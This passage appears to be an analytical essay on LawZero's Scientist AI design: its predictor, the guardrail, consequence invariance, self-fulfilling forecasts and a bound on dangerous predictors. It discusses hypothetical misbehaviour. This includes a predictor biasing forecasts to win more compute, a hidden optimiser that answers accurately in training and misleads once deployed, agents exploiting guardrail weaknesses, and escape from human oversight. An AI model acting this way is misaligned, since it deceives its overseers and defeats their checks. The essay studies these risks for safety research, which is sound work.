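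A single fact about the tea, by contrast, could help explain trial results, patients' diaries and advice in several languages. This is why Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn facts about the world and not just what people tend to write. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing.

The predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement deserves given the evidence:

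*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is any context the user supplies, and *D*ₙ is a fixed set of *n* records. *P*₀ gives the probabilities before any evidence, which are higher for simpler theories. Nobody can calculate the target exactly for questions about the whole world, so the network's output, *Q*(*y* | *x*), is an approximation.

After training, a user can ask whether nettle tea prevents migraines, which is different from asking what a website would say about it. The predictor can answer immediately or use the explainer. Suppose the explainer suggests considering whether controlled trials found an effect. The predictor thinks there is a 30% chance that they did. If they did, it gives the claim a probability of 80%, and if they didn't, 10%. Its answer is then:

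0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the explainer a "generator", think it doesn't need to be neutral, because the predictor evaluates whatever it proposes. They would be right if the predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, since it would then give the same 31% whichever factors the explainer raised. A real predictor will be somewhat inconsistent, so an explainer that raised considerations on only one side could influence it, as a lawyer can mislead a jury by choosing which true facts to mention.

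The last step is to decide whether to release the answer. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the user sees the answer and if the user sees nothing. A rule called the *guardrail* withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much. For the tea, the harm might be that people give up effective medicine, and the scaffold would probably release the 31%. LawZero contrasts this kind of case with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns only "noprediction".

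### Moral claims as things people said

Scientist AI's training data records "Torture is wrong" as "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'". Bengio and colleagues point out that philosophers all agree that people make moral claims, even though they disagree about whether those claims can be true. The predictor can learn from these records what people value. Recording moral claims this way seems to be a useful precaution if evaluative beliefs can motivate.

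The predictor may still have evaluative beliefs, though. When a record contains a claim, the explainer has to consider whether the claim is true. If contextualisation treats "torture is wrong" as a claim about the world, the predictor must assign it a probability, and a high probability looks a lot like a moral belief. If contextualisation instead treats the sentence as expressing a preference, like "Red is the best color", the predictor need not assign a probability to torture being wrong. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between these readings, and say only that the system isn't guaranteed to find the moral truth.

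Nothing in the design rewards the disposition that May thinks a moral belief needs in order to motivate. Someone who thinks moral truths motivate every rational mind would be less reassured. LawZero expects that the predictor can tell whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's main safeguard against unwanted goals is *consequence invariance*. Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor during training because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are actual, predicted or desired.

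The rule excludes reinforcement learning from users' ratings. It also excludes keeping whichever saved copy of the network made the most accurate forecasts after release, because a copy could do well on that test by making its forecasts come true. Bengio adds that developers mustn't train the network to reduce the errors it expects to make in future. Such a network could have an incentive to bias its predictions so that engineers gave it more computing power.

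LawZero compares this problem to that of a footballer who is playing for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. If his predictions were scored only on matches that had already finished, losing this one deliberately wouldn't improve his score.

Developers can still train the predictor to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers, and can add data on what happened after its release to a later training run. But the rule applies only within a single training run. If a company repeated the process for years and kept the designs its customers liked best, it would be selecting predictors for their consequences.

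Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the property. Imagine relabelling futures that seemed equally likely beforehand, for example by exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a network and its relabelled twin in the same way:

*ν*(*σQ*ₜ | *σQ*ₜ₋₁) = *ν*(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁)

Here *σ* is the relabelling, *Q*ₜ is the network after *t* steps of training, and *ν* is the probability that training changes one network into the other. If training favoured a network for making heads more likely, it would have to favour the twin equally for making tails more likely.

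One of their examples shows what this does and doesn't prevent. A counter moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. Any published probability between 25% and 75% that it will move right becomes the true probability, so a predictor could steer the counter by choosing its forecasts. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that is itself consequence-invariant and gives a 75% chance of moving right from −3 must give a 25% chance of moving right from 3.

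A predictor trying to bring the counter to 5 would give 75% in both places, so it can't be consequence-invariant. But a predictor trying to bring the counter to 0 would give 75% at −3 and 25% at 3, which is allowed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence invariance doesn't protect against a goal that the relabelling leaves unchanged. They also require it only of the training process, since a network with random settings will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Consequence invariance therefore removes an important cause of preferences but doesn't guarantee that the network will have none.

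### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor that many people trust will affect some of the things it forecasts. LawZero's answer is to ask counterfactual questions, such as how likely a bank would be to fail if the published answer were *q*. The scaffold then looks for an answer that would still be correct after people had read it:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(published answer = *q*))

The word "do" means that something sets the published answer to *q*, which is different from finding out that the answer was *q*. Suppose I learn that a careful forecaster has given a bank a 95% chance of failing. That is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If I instead imagine setting the forecast to 95% myself, I learn nothing about the bank's past, but I can still expect customers to withdraw their money.

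Suppose the predictor's answers for a bank and for a busy road are as follows:

| Published probability | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the road is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 85% | 10% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% |

In the bank example, predictions of 5% and 95% would both be accurate, but the choice between them could decide whether the bank survives. A network that made this choice itself could use it to pursue a goal. LawZero has the scaffold choose instead, using a rule that people have written and can inspect. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to choose the answer that leads to less harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the answer that commits to the least about the future.

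No published forecast of a jam on the road is accurate, because drivers avoid the road when they expect a jam and use it when they don't. If drivers switch when the forecast crosses 50%, the least inaccurate figure the scaffold can publish is near 50%, and it will still be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

All of this requires accurate answers to the counterfactual questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, then adding the observed outcomes to the training data. It is unclear how well what the predictor learns from these situations would apply to a forecast that millions of people read.

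### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards harm could still produce a harmful network by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of this. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. A rise from 1% to 2%, for example, increases the log-odds by about 0.7. The theorem, with its notation slightly simplified, is:

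*P*(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

Networks with random settings can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss, the penalty for their errors. *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. *C*_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in any band. If *R*_shell is one in a million and *C*_bad is 50, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000.

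The proof takes only a few lines, because the average across the bands can't be higher than the figure for the worst band. Showing that both factors are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R*_shell to be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. They imagine using the predictor to check a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users gradually, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and in a real network the errors could easily have a common cause. For example, a predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery might approve thousands of bad replies.

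The rarity of successful agents is also not enough by itself to show that training won't produce one. Bengio illustrates this rarity with Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of choosing well 100 times in a row. Yet AlphaGo learned to play at a superhuman level, because its training rewarded winning. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among networks with random settings, and LawZero relies on training to find one. The argument therefore depends heavily on *C*_bad, and on the claim that rewarding accuracy doesn't also lead towards danger.

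### An idealised case

Bengio and colleagues support their claim about rarity with some geometry. We can think of a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with *d* dimensions, roughly one for each question it might answer. Predictors with the same loss have arrows of the same length, and in the simplest case every direction is equally likely. Suppose that *m* of the dimensions are relevant to harm, and that a predictor can be dangerous only if at least a fraction *v* of its squared error lies in them. The dangerous share of predictors is then at most:

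exp(−(*d*/2) × [*v* ln(*v* / (*m*/*d*)) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*) / (1 − *m*/*d*))])

If there are 1,000 dimensions and 10 are relevant to harm, on average 1% of the squared error will be in those 10. With a threshold of 0.1, a dangerous predictor needs ten times that share. The expression in square brackets is then 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.144. Multiplying by 500 gives 72.2, and e^−72.2 is about 4 × 10⁻³². So before training had any effect on the proportion, at most about 4 predictors in 10³² would be dangerous.

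That figure may not hold for real networks, because their errors aren't equally likely in every direction. Training loss may penalise some errors severely and others hardly at all. A direction is called *flat* if a network can change a lot along it with little effect on its loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument is weaker if harmful errors line up with flat directions.

The effect can be very large. Suppose the loss penalises squared errors in the 10 harmful dimensions only a hundredth as much as other squared errors. Predictors with the same loss can then make errors about ten times as large in those dimensions, which would account for around half of their squared error on average. More than 99.9% of these predictors would cross the 0.1 threshold, so the bound would no longer be useful.

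Something like this could happen if training rarely included questions about harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore require these questions to have substantial weight in training. This should help, but the developers would have to know which questions mattered. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is true only to the extent that dangerous errors also noticeably affect the loss.

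### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because the algorithm would have to sort vast amounts of text correctly without deciding which disputed claims are true. They also assume that the predictor will interpret factual statements correctly in areas where its training data contains almost only opinions. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of plentiful data and computing power, and they don't say how much a useful system would need.

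The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, agents built on the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, not by what would actually happen. If nothing in the evidence available to the predictor indicated that a chemical was toxic, a perfectly honest predictor could recommend it and still count as safe.

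Bengio and colleagues also assume that an ideal predictor with a guardrail would be safe over its whole period of use, and say that anyone deploying the system would need to establish this separately. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but a thousand answers that each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 could together raise them by 10. That would turn a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%.

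Finally, the explainer makes the system state its reasons in ordinary language, but the network might contain beliefs that ordinary language can't express. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Bengio and colleagues consider it only partly solved. When asked which part of the programme might prove hard, Bengio said that the meanings of factual statements could drift inside the network. He thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out, and suggests checking the network's interpretations against those of an ordinary language model.

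### A hidden optimiser inside the network

The Sokoban network learned to plan without anyone programming it to. A critic might worry that a large predictor would similarly develop an internal optimiser with a goal, and give accurate answers only while they served that goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would be hard to hide. The predictor's judgements about the stated reasons affect its final answer, so a false rationale should create inconsistencies that training penalises. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan. To cause serious harm, it would have to misjudge many safety questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a pattern of errors is rare and that nothing in training rewards it.

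The reply about memory is fairly weak, because a network doesn't need to remember its earlier answers to be consistent with them. If it has a fixed tendency to underestimate the danger of giving AI systems more computing power, it will do so every time someone asks. The point about loss is better, but training measures loss only on the training questions. A network that could tell training from real use might answer all of those questions accurately and mislead people later. Such a network counts as dangerous under the bound, but its low training loss wouldn't expose it. We would have to rely on the argument that such networks are rare and that training doesn't favour them.

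Bengio argues more modestly about honesty that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor might leave out things it has learned, but we could trust it when it was highly confident. A guardrail can use this by blocking an action unless the predictor is confident that the probability of harm is low. This works only if finite training gets close enough to the ideal and if blocking the action is safe.

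### Staying competitive

Other critics expect Scientist AI to be too weak or too late. Bengio thinks that training a system on what is true could make it more capable than current models. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, doubted this because AI companies would have invested more in the idea if it were so promising. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies in a fierce race concentrate on small improvements to methods they already use.

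He also argues that developers could keep most of their existing techniques and data. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could predict text at least as well as a language model, because it can estimate the probability of any statement, including the statement that a given word comes next. This shows that the design doesn't rule out this ability, but not that training would produce it at a reasonable cost. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, and building a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions.

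Scientists also learn by doing experiments, and a system that only studies fixed data can't run any. The data can include results from other people's experiments, so the predictor can learn about cause and effect without acting. The scaffold can also run searches, as long as the results only inform the answer and nobody trains the predictor to influence the world through them. But an agent that designs its own experiments would probably learn faster in fields with little evidence.

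LawZero's first planned use for the predictor is less demanding. An honest predictor could replace the monitors that companies already use to check what their agents do. It would still need to understand an agent's plans well enough to notice a well-hidden danger, which may be difficult if the agent is much more capable. Wiblin pressed Bengio about time, and Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying the approach even without a guarantee of success. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make companies more likely to adopt the result.

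### Goals that return through the scaffold

Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero itself intends to build an agent around the predictor. The agent's code would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would choose what to do based on those estimates. This is much like the chess system that played whichever move its network rated highest.

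Bengio and colleagues reply that the goals would then be in code that people can read and audit, and the predictor could reject actions that seemed harmful. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network. But choosing the best of many actions also tends to select ones the predictor has misjudged. Suppose the scaffold considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and the predictor approves 1% of the harmful ones, so that one gets through on average. If harmful plans tend to achieve the user's goal more effectively because they cut corners, the scaffold may choose that one.

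Bengio recognises that an agent might exploit weaknesses in the guardrail and says he has plans to prevent this. He told Wiblin that similar mathematics could provide guarantees for an agent, but the 2026 paper doesn't cover agents, and LawZero describes this as current research.

Other people could also build agents from the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might accept only factual questions and refuse questions about how agents would behave. A user then couldn't ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug, but might still be able to ask, for one possible action after another, whether it would lead to a certain result. Each of those questions is factual and needn't mention an agent, so the guardrail would have to detect the harm in the individual questions.

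### Experiments so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scale, but they give no results. The claim that this kind of training won't create preferences therefore has only theoretical support for now.

Some of the theory's assumptions are easier to test than others. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern what is true or what someone said, and checking whether its answers stay the same when researchers rephrase or translate a question. A predictor that had only learned to imitate people might do badly on these tests.

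LawZero could get quicker results by starting from an existing language model and retraining it on contextualised data. Bengio and colleagues think this could provide evidence about the method's advantages, although the full design starts from random weights. If the retrained model had unwanted goals, researchers would have to work out whether they came from the new training or from the original model's imitation of people.

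Researchers could test *C*_bad by comparing networks with similar loss and checking whether anything that affects their training, such as the direction of the next adjustment, predicts which ones are dangerous. If something did, training could favour the dangerous networks by accident.

Researchers could test *R*_shell by training many networks from different random starts and looking for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would count strongly against the claim that such networks are rare, but finding none would prove little. *R*_shell is defined by untrained networks with random settings, and hardly any of those predict well, so researchers would have almost no examples from the low-loss bands, which matter most for a useful predictor.
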